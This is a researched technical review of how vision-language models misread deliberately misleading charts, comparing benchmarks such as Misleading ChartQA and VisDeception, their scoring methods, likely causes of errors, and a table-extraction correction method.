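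Both successors did better on misleading charts but not on ordinary ones. GPT-5.6 Sol improved by 15 points, or 21 of the 140 tasks, which is more than chance would usually produce. Resistance to misleaders can therefore improve separately from general chart reading, and a score on ordinary charts is a poor measure of it. Both successors still failed nearly half the tasks with misleading charts.

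The drop in success rate on these tasks is easier to interpret than the success rates themselves. An agent can read a chart correctly and still fail by running out of steps, and it receives a text summary of the page along with the screenshots. The step limit and the summary were the same for both versions of a task, so their effects largely cancel out in the difference. They still affect each success rate, so 54.3% here doesn't mean that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer 54.3% of direct questions about the same charts correctly.

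## Separating deception from ordinary chart-reading errors

A drop in accuracy from ordinary to misleading charts shows that misleaders cause errors, but it doesn't show which of a model's errors they caused. Suppose a model has to say how much sales rose in the home-sales chart whose axis starts at 15,000. The true figure is 5.1%. If the model answers that sales more than doubled, it has compared the heights of the bars and given the trap answer. If it answers 8%, it has probably misjudged the top of a bar, which could happen on any chart. An accuracy score counts both answers as equally wrong, but removing the misleader would help only with the first.

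Researchers have separated deception from ordinary chart-reading errors by checking whether a model's answer changes with the chart's design, recording which wrong option it picks, and measuring how much larger its error is on the misleading chart.

### Does the answer change?

Checking whether a chart's design changes a model's answer doesn't require a correct answer. Tonglet and colleagues showed their 19 models from 2023 and 2024 four pairs of charts by Claire Lauer and Shaun O'Brien, including the two home-sales charts, and asked for a rating from 1 to 6 on each chart. A model that rates the two charts in a pair differently has responded to the design. The comparison works for questions such as whether sales rose "a little" or "a lot", which have no single correct rating. It also cancels out a model's tendency to give high ratings, since that tendency affects both charts.

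| Chart pair | p-value for the change in rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart, truncated axis | 0.007 |
| Line chart, truncated axis | 0.006 |
| Bubble chart, sizes that don't match the values | 0.36 |
| Pie chart, 3D effect | 0.49 |

The p-values come from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the models' changes in rating by size and compares the upward changes with the downward ones. A small p-value means that a result this lopsided would be unlikely if the design made no difference. Both p-values for truncated axes are below 0.0125, a stricter threshold that accounts for running four tests.

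Bubbles and 3D pies may still mislead models. In Lauer and O'Brien (2020), *How People Are Influenced by Deceptive Tactics in Everyday Charts and Graphs*, 329 people each saw one of four versions of a bar, line, pie and bubble chart, and the deceptive versions misled them with all four chart types. Earlier coursework in data visualisation made no difference. Tonglet and colleagues report that the average gap between the two ratings was similar for models and people, although the models gave slightly higher ratings overall. Models may therefore be about as susceptible as people to all four designs, but 19 models are too few to confirm this for bubbles and 3D pies.

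The sample has other weaknesses. Five of the 19 models are different sizes of InternVL2.5, so their ratings are hardly independent. Each design also appears in only one pair of charts, so a different 3D pie chart, for example, might have had a stronger effect. Tonglet and colleagues call these results preliminary.

Even with a large sample, a consistency test does not measure accuracy. A model that answers 3 to every question is perfectly consistent, and so is one that misreads both charts in the same way. The test will also count a model as misled if it is wrong about the ordinary chart but happens to be right about the misleading one.

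In 2025, *The Perils of Chart Deception* applied this criterion in a larger test, with 800 pairs of charts, ten models and a seven-point scale. Inverted axes significantly shifted the answers of all ten models, distorted aspect ratios shifted those of nine, and truncated axes shifted those of seven. The models also had to justify their answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly pointed out the inversion in 79 of the 100 charts with an inverted axis. Its answers across those 100 charts still shifted significantly. A significant shift shows that a design affects a model, but the effect may come from a minority of the charts.

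### Which wrong answer does the model choose?

Every question in Misleading ChartQA has one wrong option marked in advance as the trap answer, so Chen and colleagues could classify each response as correct, the trap answer or another error. The first three rows below are from their sample of 605 questions, and the others are from tests by Zhang and colleagues on the official set of 305. None of the models used a correction method.

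| Model | Correct | Trap answers | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.38% | 25.38% | 49.24% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 31.05% | 25.47% | 43.48% |
| GPT-4o | 34.91% | 38.44% | 26.65% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45.57% | 40.00% | 14.43% |
| o4-mini | 55.08% | 34.43% | 10.49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.21% | 20.98% | 11.80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.49% | 19.34% | 10.16% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash have similar accuracy but fail in different ways. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the trap answer about as often as random guessing would, so many of its errors seem to come from general trouble reading charts. GPT-4o chose the trap much more often than the other wrong options combined.

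Some trap answers will be ordinary mistakes that happened to fall on the trap. The figures for random guessing imply that a typical question has two wrong options besides the trap. If ordinary mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong options, they would produce about half as many trap answers as other errors. For Qwen3-VL-8B that would be about 7 points, leaving roughly 33 points of trap answers that ordinary mistakes don't explain. The remainder is about 14 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. This correction is rough because wrong options are rarely equally tempting, but the raw trap rate overstates the deception.

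Sorting errors into trap answers and other errors also helps explain why one model is better than another. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 76 more of the 305 questions correctly than Qwen3-VL-8B. It gave 63 fewer trap answers and made 13 fewer other errors, so most of its advantage comes from avoiding traps. Even so, 59 of Gemini's 90 errors were trap answers.

Chen and colleagues also broke down the results by misleader. When an axis ran in an unconventional direction, the models gave the trap answer 66.89% of the time and another wrong answer 8.63% of the time, for an accuracy of 24.48%. Accuracy was nearly as low on charts with an unsuitable axis range, at 28.99%, but the errors were more evenly split, with trap answers 33.33% of the time and other wrong answers 37.68%. When shapes were out of proportion to the data, the split was 18.60% to 40.70%, which is close to the one-to-two ratio expected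 from guessing, so the models got many of those questions wrong without particularly favoring the trap answer.

In Chen and colleagues' table, correct answers and trap answers together make up more than 75% of responses for only four of the 16 models, although they write that this is true of most models.

Zhang and colleagues describe the "other" errors as unrelated to visual deception, for example failures to read text in the image, but the sorting doesn't establish this. A dual axis can lead a model to read a line against the wrong scale, and if the resulting number isn't the marked trap, the error counts as "other" even though the misleader caused it. A model can also reach the trap answer by misreading a label. A tester could check for this by asking the same question about an ordinary version of the chart and seeing how often the model picks the same option, but Misleading ChartQA has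 no ordinary versions.

The split between trap answers and other errors is also less stable than the accuracy. In a separate experiment by Zhang and colleagues on what appears to be the same unaided Qwen3-VL-8B, the model gave trap answers to 27.21% of the questions and made other errors on 20.66%. Its trap rate differs by almost 13 points between the two runs, about twice the difference in accuracy. On the 110 charts that Zhang and colleagues collected from earlier studies, its errors were almost evenly divided, with 31.82% traps and 32.73% others. A high proportion of trap answers may therefore depend as much on how the questions were written as on the model.

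### How much does the error grow?

Mahbub and colleagues published the VisDeception test in July 2026 as a successor to the 2025 study. It uses both paired charts and known correct answers, with 100 pairs in each of eight categories: truncated axes, inverted axes, dual axes, distorted aspect ratios, 3D projections, bubbles scaled by radius, chart types that don't suit the data, and misleading map colours. The underlying tables come from ChartQA.

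Each question has seven ordered options. For a trend, these run from a strong decrease (1) to a strong increase (7). A script works out the correct option from the data table, so how the chart is drawn doesn't affect it. One pair compares the revenues of Manchester United and Liverpool, which differ by about 15%, and the correct answer is option 3.

The Deception Score is the average extra error that the misleading charts cause:

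Deception Score = (1/N) × Σ (|Mᵢ − Gᵢ| − |Oᵢ − Gᵢ|)

N is the number of pairs, and Σ means the sum over them. For pair i, Gᵢ is the correct option, Oᵢ is the model's answer for the ordinary chart, and Mᵢ is its answer for the misleading one. In the paper's example, the correct answer is 3, and the model chooses 4 for the ordinary chart and 6 for the misleading one. Its errors are 1 and 3, so the pair contributes 2. A pair can contribute from −6 to +6, and a negative value means the model did better on the misleading chart.

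The paper is inconsistent about how many charts and responses it used and which models it tested. It describes 800 ordinary and 800 misleading charts, or 800 pairs, but the results section refers to 1,600 pairs. It gives the number of responses as 32,000 in some passages and 48,000 in others. Ten models answering questions on 1,600 images would give 16,000 responses unaided and another 16,000 with the correction method the paper also tests, which supports the lower figure. The list of models includes three versions of InternVL 3.5 that have no results and omits Qwen3-VL-32B, which does have results. The text also refers to Claude 3.5 Haiku where the tables list Claude Haiku 4.5.

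The scores below come from the tables. The last column is an average calculated from the published scores for the seven categories other than inverted axes.

| Model | Deception Score | Inverted axes | Other seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.099 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.109 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.251 | 2.57 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.323 | 1.99 | 0.08 |
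| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.422 | 2.19 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 0.502 | 1.97 | 0.29 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.530 | 2.43 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.561 | 2.61 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.621 | 2.11 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.638 | 2.09 | 0.43 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores don't show how today's leading models perform. Qwen3-VL-32B scored worse than the 4B version despite being larger. The two Gemini models differ by 0.01, which is too small to matter because it amounts to a total of eight steps on the answer scale over 800 pairs.

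Inverted axes were the worst category for all ten models except Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did worst on map colours (0.37). They also account for much of the ranking. Gemma 3 12B has more than three times the overall score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the two are level on the other seven categories. For a tester who expects few inverted axes, the category scores are more useful than the overall score.

The answer scale makes inverted axes look worse than truncated ones. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer is a moderate increase (6), but Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the inverted chart as a moderate decrease (2), an error of four steps. A truncated axis that makes a difference look somewhat larger might move the answer by only one or two steps. If every trend were moderate and GPT-4o had read all the ordinary charts correctly, its score of 1.97 would mean that it reversed about half of the trends.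 A model can therefore have the same score in two categories without being misled equally often in both.

Measuring error against the correct answer still reveals effects that a consistency test can miss. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an extra error of 2.19 on inverted axes and 0.32 on unsuitable chart types, yet the signed-rank test gave much stronger evidence for the smaller effect (p = 0.00000004, compared with p = 0.01 for inverted axes). This is probably because an inverted axis lowers the ratings of rising lines and raises those of falling ones. These changes partly cancel out in a test that compares upward with downward shifts, but each adds to the Deception Score.

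### How a model can improve its score by getting worse

Because the Deception Score is a difference between two errors, it falls when the error on misleading charts shrinks, but also when the error on ordinary charts grows. The paper's example shows the problem if the model's answers change while the correct answer stays at 3:

| Answer for the ordinary chart | Answer for the misleading chart | Contribution to the score |
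|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 − 3 = 0 |

The first row is the original example. In the second row, the model does better on the misleading chart. In the third, it only does worse on the ordinary chart, but the contribution falls by the same amount. In the last row, the model is badly wrong about both charts and still gets a perfect score of 0.

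The last row may roughly describe Qwen3-VL-2B. It scored exactly 0 on both dual and truncated axes, and the table has no signed-rank result for either. That test can't be calculated when no answer changes, so the model probably gave the same answer to both charts in all 200 pairs. It more likely gave a stock answer without reading the charts closely than was immune to both designs, because it is the smallest model in the group and had the second-highest score on inverted axes. The two zeros help give it the third-best overall score.

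The same problem affects comparisons between models. A model with an average error of 0.2 on ordinary charts and 0.7 on misleading charts scores 0.5, the difference between the two. A model with errors of 2.0 and 2.5 gets the same score, even though it is too inaccurate to use on either kind of chart.

Mahbub and colleagues recognise that the Deception Score needs context, and say they report it with the errors on ordinary and misleading charts. However, their results tables contain only the score. When a correction method lowers the score, readers can't tell how much of the fall comes from better answers on misleading charts and how much from worse answers on ordinary ones. Anyone who uses the score to judge a correction method should publish both average errors, before and after correction.

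## Why the models give the wrong answer

A model may answer a question about a misleading chart wrongly because it judges by the shapes and ignores the tick values, misreads the values, fails to notice that the chart doesn't contain the answer, or gets the arithmetic wrong. The right fix depends on the cause. Replacing the picture with a table could help a model that judges by shape, but not one that can't work out a percentage.

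### Accuracy by misleader

Tonglet and colleagues scored 19 models from 2023 and 2024 on each misleader. The table gives the models' average score for every misleader with at least five questions. The paper states seven of these averages, and the other five are calculated from its scores for each model.

| Misleader | Questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading annotations (text that contradicts the data) | 5 | 50.5% |
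| Misrepresentation | 7 | 44.4% |
| Uneven ticks | 12 | 38.2% |
| Dual axis | 8 | 35.5% |
| Inverted axis | 26 | 28.1% |
| Truncated axis | 21 | 25.1% |
| Odd item order | 9 | 24.6% |
| Unsuitable axis range | 15 | 20.0% |
| Inappropriate aggregation | 8 | 19.7% |
| 3D effects | 12 | 11.0% |
| Cherry-picking | 6 | 10.5% |
| Area encoding | 5 | 7.4% |

Seven of these twelve categories have only five to nine questions, so their averages are very uncertain. In a category of five, replacing a question that every model gets wrong with one that every model gets right would raise the average by 20 points. Testing 19 models doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, because they all answer the same questions. The average for cherry-picking is especially unreliable, because 14 of the 19 models got none of the six questions right, while GPT-4o got five and GPT-4 got three.

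Question format also affects the order. Eight of the twelve questions on 3D effects ask for a ranking, which is almost impossible to guess, and the models got only 3% of those right. On the other four they averaged 26%, about the same as for truncated axes.

People and models find different misleaders hard, although both struggle with 3D effects. People read area encoding correctly 91.5% of the time but dual axes only 16.1% of the time. These human scores come from CHARTOM alone, whereas the model averages cover every question in a category, so the comparison is approximate. The models' apparent advantage on dual axes may also mean little, because their score of 35.5% is not far above the 31.3% that guessing gets on the multiple-choice questions on average. Perhaps people score lower because they read the two lines well enough to draw the wrong conclusion from them, while many of the models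 were guessing.

### Judging by shape

Mahbub and colleagues suggest that models rely too much on a chart's visual appearance. For truncated axes, there is good evidence that the wrong answers don't come from an inability to read the values. InternVL2.5-8B, an open model from 2024, wrote out a correct data table for 81% of the charts with truncated axes but answered only 29% of the questions about them correctly. It could evidently recover the values when asked for them, but it didn't use them to answer the questions. For charts with inverted axes, it wrote out a correct table only 15% of the time.

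Tonglet and colleagues found something similar when they asked three mid-sized models to write out the axis labels and ticks, then gave that text back with the chart and the question. In a sample of 30 misleading charts, each model copied the axes correctly for 20 to 25 charts but still gave the wrong answer for 15 to 18 of those. Correct axes don't help with 3D effects or misrepresentation, so some of those errors don't show whether the models used the tick values. But the researchers report that the models often seemed to ignore the axis text and follow the image.

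The models may follow charting conventions as well as shapes. One question used a map with an inverted colour scale, on which darker shades stood for lower values. InternVL2.5-8B correctly wrote that North Carolina was darker than Arizona, but it applied the usual rule that darker means more and concluded that a predatory species was more common in North Carolina. Conventions can even affect how models copy text. When the ticks on an axis were uneven, the models tended to write down evenly spaced ones that weren't on the chart.

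A model can notice a chart's misleading feature and still answer incorrectly. In a comparison of 50 misleading charts, Mahbub and colleagues describe a case in which Gemini 2.5 Flash recorded that an axis was inverted and then answered as if it weren't. Chen and colleagues asked models to mark the misleading part of a chart before answering. When they examined the failures by hand, they found that the model had marked the wrong part in more than half of them. Among models that marked the right part and explained it, a third still got the question wrong.

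These experiments measure what models do, and the cause inside the model is still conjecture. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (Dong and Crisan, 2025) mapped which parts of the input influenced a model's answer, and found that models could locate the important features of a chart and connect them with data values. That fits poorly with the simple explanation that models look at the wrong part of the picture, but a model can find the axis and still give it too little weight. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) points out that reading any chart means combining text, numerals, shapes and curves, so the failure could also occur when the model combines them.

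Only some visual changes affect the answers. In *The Plot Thickens*, Valentim and Dhanoa (2025) expanded VLAT from 12 charts to 380 by varying the chart type, colours and title. They put each question 20 times to both GPT-4o and a Gemini model, which the paper calls 2.0 Pro in one place and 1.5 Flash in another. The chart type and the wording of the title significantly changed accuracy, but the colour palette did not. Tonglet and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models are vulnerable to the choice of palette, although it found no significant effect of palette. The effect of titles also shows that a chart's text, and not only its shape, influences the answer.

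### Misreading the values

The 19 models got about half the questions on ordinary charts wrong, so they must also make many errors on misleading charts that have nothing to do with the misleader. Such errors may explain most of the low score on area encoding. In *Benchmarking Visual Language Models on Standardized Visualization Literacy Tests*, Pandey and Ottley (2025) tested four models from 2024 on VLAT, which uses ordinary charts. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 96% on line charts but from 18.6% to 61.4% on bubble charts, which represent numbers by area. If models have trouble with ordinary bubble charts, a score of 7.4% on area encoding is weak evidence that the design deceived them. Chen and colleagues' results support this, because shapes out of proportion to the data led to far more ordinary errors than trap answers.

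With inverted axes, misreading values and judging by shape are hard to separate. A model that assumes higher means more will misread a point near the top of the chart as a large number. InternVL2.5-8B's low rate of correct tables for inverted axes suggests that the inversion often makes the model misread values before it starts reasoning about the question.

Multiple-choice questions can hide misread values. For one question, InternVL2.5-8B had to calculate the calories in a KFC item as a proportion of those in a Burger King item. It read a wrong value from the bar chart, calculated 94.2%, and chose the nearest option, "around 90%", which was the correct answer. A free-text question with a 5% tolerance might have exposed the error.

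### Missing that the chart can't answer

With a cherry-picked chart, the right answer is often that the question can't be settled. The 10.5% average suggests that most models from 2023 and 2024 rarely recognised this. Chen and colleagues' larger test gives a less extreme result. Models answered 31.72% of questions on cherry-picked charts correctly, but gave the trap answer in 52.21% of responses and made other errors in only 16.07%. The models also did worse on faults in the data as a group (29.71%) than on faults in how shapes and colours represent the data (40.97%). Chen and colleagues think this is because training models to match words to images prepares them better for visible inconsistencies than for missing data, but they did not test that idea.

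Models may give wrong answers partly because they rarely decline to answer. In trials before their main experiment, Pandey and Ottley found that models never chose the "Omit" option unless the prompt explicitly mentioned it. With clearer instructions, Gemini 1.5 Pro skipped 22.5% of the questions and the other models skipped 7% to 8%. This evidence is indirect, because skipping a question when unsure isn't the same as concluding that the chart lacks the answer. But it does mean that a prompt that demands an answer can produce one even when the right response is "cannot be inferred".

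The ability to recognize cherry-picking doesn't seem to follow from reading charts well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best overall score of the 19 models on misleading charts but got none of the six cherry-picking questions right, while GPT-4o got five. With only six questions, the difference could reflect how readily each model picks "cannot be inferred", whether or not it understands why.

### Arithmetic and written reasoning

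Tonglet and colleagues looked for calculation errors by asking three models to write out their reasoning steps before the final answer (a chain of thought). They then sorted the results for 30 misleading charts by hand. The paper's caption describes the numbers as percentages, but each column adds up to 30, so they must be counts.

| Result | Qwen2VL-7B | Ovis1.6-9B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
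| Wrong because of the misleader | 14 | 18 | 15 |
| Wrong because of mathematical reasoning | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Right answer, faulty mathematics | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Right answer and reasoning | 10 | 6 | 10 |

The misleader accounts for 47 of the 58 wrong answers (81%), so arithmetic was a minor cause for these models. Reclassifying a few debatable cases wouldn't change that. But the analysis has no category for misread values, so misreadings unrelated to the misleader had to be put in another category, and the true share of errors caused by misleaders could be lower. A model's written explanation also may not match the process that produced its answer, so the analysis is better evidence of where the stated reasoning goes wrong than of what happens inside the model.

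If arithmetic were the main problem, asking for written steps should help a lot. Used alone, chain of thought brought Tonglet and colleagues' three models mostly modest gains, on both misleading and ordinary charts. The exception was InternVL2.5-8B, which gained more than 10 points on misleading charts. They conclude that it isn't an effective correction by itself. In Chen and colleagues' test it improved nine of the 16 models, left one unchanged and made six worse, and the largest gain was 5 points. The changes for five of the larger models, in percentage points, were:

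| Model | Accuracy | Trap answers | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +2.9 | +5.8 | −8.7 |
| o1 | +3.7 | +1.9 | −5.6 |
| GPT-4o | +1.8 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +3.9 | −7.4 | +3.6 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | −1.6 | +4.8 | −3.2 |

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and InternVL2.5-78B, written reasoning reduced other errors but led to more trap answers. This would make sense if careful steps prevent slips but start from the same mistaken impression of the chart. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the opposite pattern, so the effect isn't general. All these models are old, and many newer ones reason before answering without being asked. One of the newer models, o4-mini, still gave trap answers to 34% of the questions in Zhang and colleagues' test.

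### Remembered facts

A model can also get a question right without using the chart. The real misleading charts in Tonglet and colleagues' test date from 2022 or earlier, so a model may have learned about the events in training. Of the 22 questions that general knowledge could answer, GPT-4o got 17 (77%) right with the chart and 11 (50%) without it. With three or four options per question, guessing would yield about six or seven correct answers, so memory probably accounted for four or five of the 11.

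Memorization can help a model answer correctly about a well-known chart. If the model has memorized the number of deaths from a disease, the height of the bars hardly affects its answer. Memorization can't help with figures that didn't exist when the model was trained, and people mostly ask about charts because the data are new to them. Outdated data could even lead the model to a wrong answer if a trend has since reversed, although this test didn't examine that.

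The models' lower averages on CALVI and CHARTOM, which use invented data, are therefore a better guide to performance on new charts than their average on the real charts. Memory may not explain the whole difference. Tonglet and colleagues note that the real charts may also have been simpler or their questions easier.

Other researchers have tried to remove the effect of memory from tests that use ordinary charts. Hong, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Visualization Literacy?*, made versions of VLAT without real-world references. The concern also applies to current models. *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* (2026) aims to separate reading a chart from remembering facts in 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

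### Why progress on ChartQA doesn't carry over

High scores on ChartQA don't guarantee that a model can read the basic parts of a chart. In *Plot Twist* (2024), Razeghi, Dasgupta and colleagues asked five popular models elementary questions about axis ranges and values, and concluded that such models don't comprehend simple chart details. A model that can't reliably tell where an axis starts can still correctly name the tallest bar on an ordinary chart.

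Progress on ChartQA does carry over to some misleaders. The table below compares the five models that did worst on ChartQA with the five that did best, using averages calculated from Tonglet and colleagues' scores.

| Misleader | Five lowest on ChartQA | Five highest on ChartQA |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated axis | 13% | 49% |
| Misrepresentation | 26% | 57% |
| Uneven ticks | 37% | 43% |
| Unsuitable axis range | 21% | 23% |
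| Inverted axis | 33% | 32% |
| Dual axis | 48% | 25% |

The stronger chart-reading models did far better on truncated axes and misrepresentation, though not uniformly. InternVL2.5-26B, one of the top five on ChartQA, got only 3 of the 21 questions on truncated axes right. The stronger models had no advantage on inverted axes, the largest category. They did worse on dual axes, like people, but that group has only eight questions.

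One explanation is that a model can score well on ChartQA by reading values accurately, and that skill is enough to avoid being misled by a truncated axis or a bar that contradicts its label. Reading an inverted axis correctly requires dropping the assumption that a higher position means a larger value. Professional publishers nearly always follow that convention, so relying on it barely lowers a model's ChartQA score, and training on similar charts would strengthen the habit. This explanation fits the pattern in the table but remains conjecture, because the 19 models also differ in size, design and training data, any of which could produce the same pattern. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model on the same charts, with some of the axes inverted for one copy only, and compare their scores on new inverted charts.

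## Answering from the extracted table alone

If models go wrong because they rely on a chart's shapes, a model that is not given the shapes should do better. In table-based question answering, one model extracts the data table from the chart, and a second model answers the question from the table without the image.

### The procedure

Tonglet and colleagues carried it out in three steps:

1. A multimodal language model receives the chart and an instruction to generate the underlying data table. The instruction asks for vertical bars between columns, a new line for each row, and no other output.
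2. The table goes into a new prompt as plain text, followed by the question. For multiple choice the prompt also lists the options, and for a ranking it asks for a list.
3. A text-only language model, Qwen2.5-7B from 2024, reads this prompt and gives only its final answer.

The method removes the image after the first step, and the gains depend on its removal. When the prompt included both the image and the extracted table, accuracy on misleading charts did not improve significantly.

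The extraction prompt doesn't include the question or mention that the chart may be misleading. The method can run on any chart without anyone identifying its misleader first, and one table can be used for several questions. But because the first model extracts the table without the question, it may leave out details needed for the answer. If a question refers to "the red line" and the table's columns are labeled only by country, the second model doesn't have the information to pick the right column.

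The GDP chart with uneven ticks shows what the second model has to do. Because of the ticks, the drawn line suggests that GDP per head grew faster from 2005 to 2008 than from 2000 to 2003. The extracted table has a value for every year from 2000 to 2009, of which the question needs four:

| Period | First year | Last year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2003 | $10,000 | $25,000 | $15,000 |
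| 2005 to 2008 | $31,000 | $38,000 | $7,000 |

The earlier increase is more than twice the later one, so the right answer is that GDP per head grew faster in the earlier period. It also grew faster in relative terms, by 150% compared with 23% in the later period.

This question can be answered correctly from a rather inaccurate table. Even if all four values were wrong in the least favorable direction, the answer would stay the same as long as each error was below $2,000. A free-text question about the size of the first increase would require a much more accurate table, because the usual 5% tolerance allows a total error of only $750.

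### Origins in general chart reading

Answering from an extracted table was a general method for chart questions before anyone used it to counter misleading charts. *DePlot* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) trained a small model with 282 million parameters to turn a chart into a table, then passed the table to a large language model along with one worked example. DePlot builds on the model from *MatCha* (Liu, Piccinno and colleagues, 2022), which learned to recover the data table or the plotting code from a chart as preparation for answering questions. MatCha itself answers from the image, but it can also write out tables.

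The task was split because the models that could read charts at the time were poor at reasoning, while the large language models that reasoned well couldn't see images. One question in the DePlot paper asks for the combined shares of Indonesia and Ireland minus the share of Mauritania. MatCha, working from the image, answered 0.07. A language model given DePlot's table added 2.88 and 2.33, subtracted 4.15, and got the correct answer, 1.06.

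On ChartQA's human-written questions, the best version of this system scored 67.6%, compared with 38.2% for MatCha. On PlotQA, a larger test with machine-written questions, it scored 66.6%, compared with 91.5% for MatCha. Liu and colleagues give two reasons why it trailed MatCha on PlotQA. The questions follow a few templates that MatCha had learned from thousands of examples, and many ask about colours, shapes or directions, which the table leaves out.

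They also show that such a loss can go unnoticed when a model answers correctly by luck. One question was whether the average of certain bars, 33, exceeded the highest value of the grey bar. The table didn't record which bar was grey. One language model used a value of 26 from the light blue bars and happened to answer "yes" correctly. Another used 79 and wrongly answered "no".

Tonglet and colleagues acknowledge that models that work directly from the image have since overtaken this approach on standard tests. They revived it because losing visual information, though a handicap on ordinary charts, could help when that information is misleading.

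### Gains and losses on three models

Tonglet and colleagues tested the method on their 143 questions about misleading charts and 124 about ordinary ones. They used three open models from 2024 that had scored below the random baseline on the misleading charts.

| Model | Misleading, from the image | Misleading, from the table | Ordinary, from the image | Ordinary, from the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
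| Qwen2VL-7B | 22.4% | 42.0% | 48.4% | 41.1% |
| Ovis1.6-9B | 24.5% | 39.9% | 56.5% | 47.6% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 23.8% | 44.1% | 57.3% | 52.4% |

With the table alone, each model answered 22 to 29 more questions correctly on misleading charts. All three gains were significant by McNemar's test, which compares how many answers changed from wrong to right with how many changed from right to wrong. On ordinary charts, each model answered 6 to 11 fewer questions correctly, and the loss was significant for two of the three models.

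The paper's figures are slightly inconsistent. Its text gives a largest gain of 19.6 points and a largest loss of 8.5, but the scores above work out to 20.3 and 8.9. The scores without the table also differ from those in the paper's main experiment by one to three questions. Measured from the main experiment's scores, Qwen2VL-7B and Ovis1.6-9B would each lose 9.7 points on ordinary charts. Either way, these models show a large gain on misleading charts and a smaller but real loss on ordinary ones.

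Answering from the extracted table only partly restores accuracy on misleading charts. It recovered 75% of the shortfall for Qwen2VL-7B, 61% for InternVL2.5-8B and 48% for Ovis1.6-9B, measured against each model's original score on ordinary charts. These percentages are approximate because the two sets contain partly different questions. After the fix, Qwen2VL-7B's scores on the two kinds of chart are almost equal, partly because its score on ordinary charts fell.

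With the table, InternVL2.5-8B was slightly more accurate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the 19 older models, was with the images (39.9%), but it still got more than half of the questions wrong. Some of those errors are unavoidable with this method because a table keeps faults such as a misleading order of items.

### Why ordinary charts suffer

Tonglet and colleagues attribute the losses on ordinary charts to extraction, which introduces wrong values or drops information needed to answer the question. An ordinary chart has no misleader to remove, so the conversion can only lose information. The size of this loss depends on the extractor. In 2022, the best system in the ChartQA paper lost 16 points when it used extracted tables instead of the original ones.

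Extraction has improved since then but still causes errors. *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that current models usually get the rows and columns right but struggle with exact values when the chart doesn't print them. For this reason, Mahbub and colleagues' correction method keeps the image beside the extracted data, but this also keeps the misleading shapes in the model's input.

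But results with chain of thought suggest that extraction isn't the only cause. Tonglet and colleagues repeated the test and had the models write out their reasoning before answering. The loss on ordinary charts fell almost to zero for Qwen2VL-7B and became a small gain for InternVL2.5-8B. Reasoning in the answering step can't correct a wrong value in the table, so at least part of the original loss probably came from the second model having to answer immediately when the question required a calculation.

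Chain of thought had no significant effect on the method's results for misleading charts, but it improved the trade-off by reducing the method's downside. The researchers advise caution because the effect varied between models.

The comparison also somewhat favors the combination, because the baseline model answered directly from the image without chain of thought. Chain of thought alone improved accuracy on ordinary charts too, so someone who already uses it with the image could still lose accuracy by switching to the table. A fair measure of that loss would use chain of thought in both versions.

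The original method relied on such reasoning. In the DePlot experiments, the language model FlanPaLM scored 57.8% on ChartQA's human-written questions when it wrote out its steps. Taking the most common of ten answers raised this to 62.2%. The 67.6% result came from combining these answers with those of a second model, Codex, which wrote short programs to do the arithmetic. A system that returns only a final answer from the table is a weak version of the method, so a test of what table-based question answering can do should at least allow written reasoning or code.

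### How much depends on each model

Tonglet and colleagues tried four other extractors: DePlot, MatCha, the chart specialist ChartGemma, and GPT-5-mini, a commercial model from 2025. Qwen2.5-7B answered the questions in every case. The ChartGemma and GPT-5-mini scores below are calculated from the published changes.

| Model that extracts the table | Misleading charts | Ordinary charts |
|---|---|---|
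| MatCha | 42.7% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2VL-7B | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| DePlot | 44.1% | 46.0% |
| ChartGemma | 46.2% | 46.8% |
| Ovis1.6-9B | 39.9% | 47.6% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 44.1% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 44.1% | 61.4% |

When models answer from the table alone, their scores on misleading charts all lie within about 6 points of each other, which is less than the margin of error of a single score. Whether a model gains or loses therefore depends mainly on how well it did from the images. ChartGemma, which extracts tables well but answers questions badly, had scored only 18.9% on misleading charts and 23.4% on ordinary ones. It gained 27.3 and 23.4 points, the largest gains of any model. GPT-5-mini had scored 53.2% and 81.5%, so it lost 9.1 and 20.1 points.

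GPT-5-mini's losses are weak evidence against answering from tables, because the experiment replaced the image with a table and also replaced GPT-5-mini with a 7-billion-parameter model with much weaker reasoning. Tonglet and colleagues attribute the losses to the weaker reasoning, but their experiment can't separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of removing the image.

The evaluation lacks a control in which a strong model answers from the table alone. GPT-5-mini, for example, could answer from the table it extracted, without seeing the image. If it scored above 53.2% on the misleading charts, the method would still help a model of its class. If it scored well below 81.5% on the ordinary charts, the loss of accuracy there would come from the table. Repeating the test with the original data tables would show how much perfect extraction could improve accuracy.

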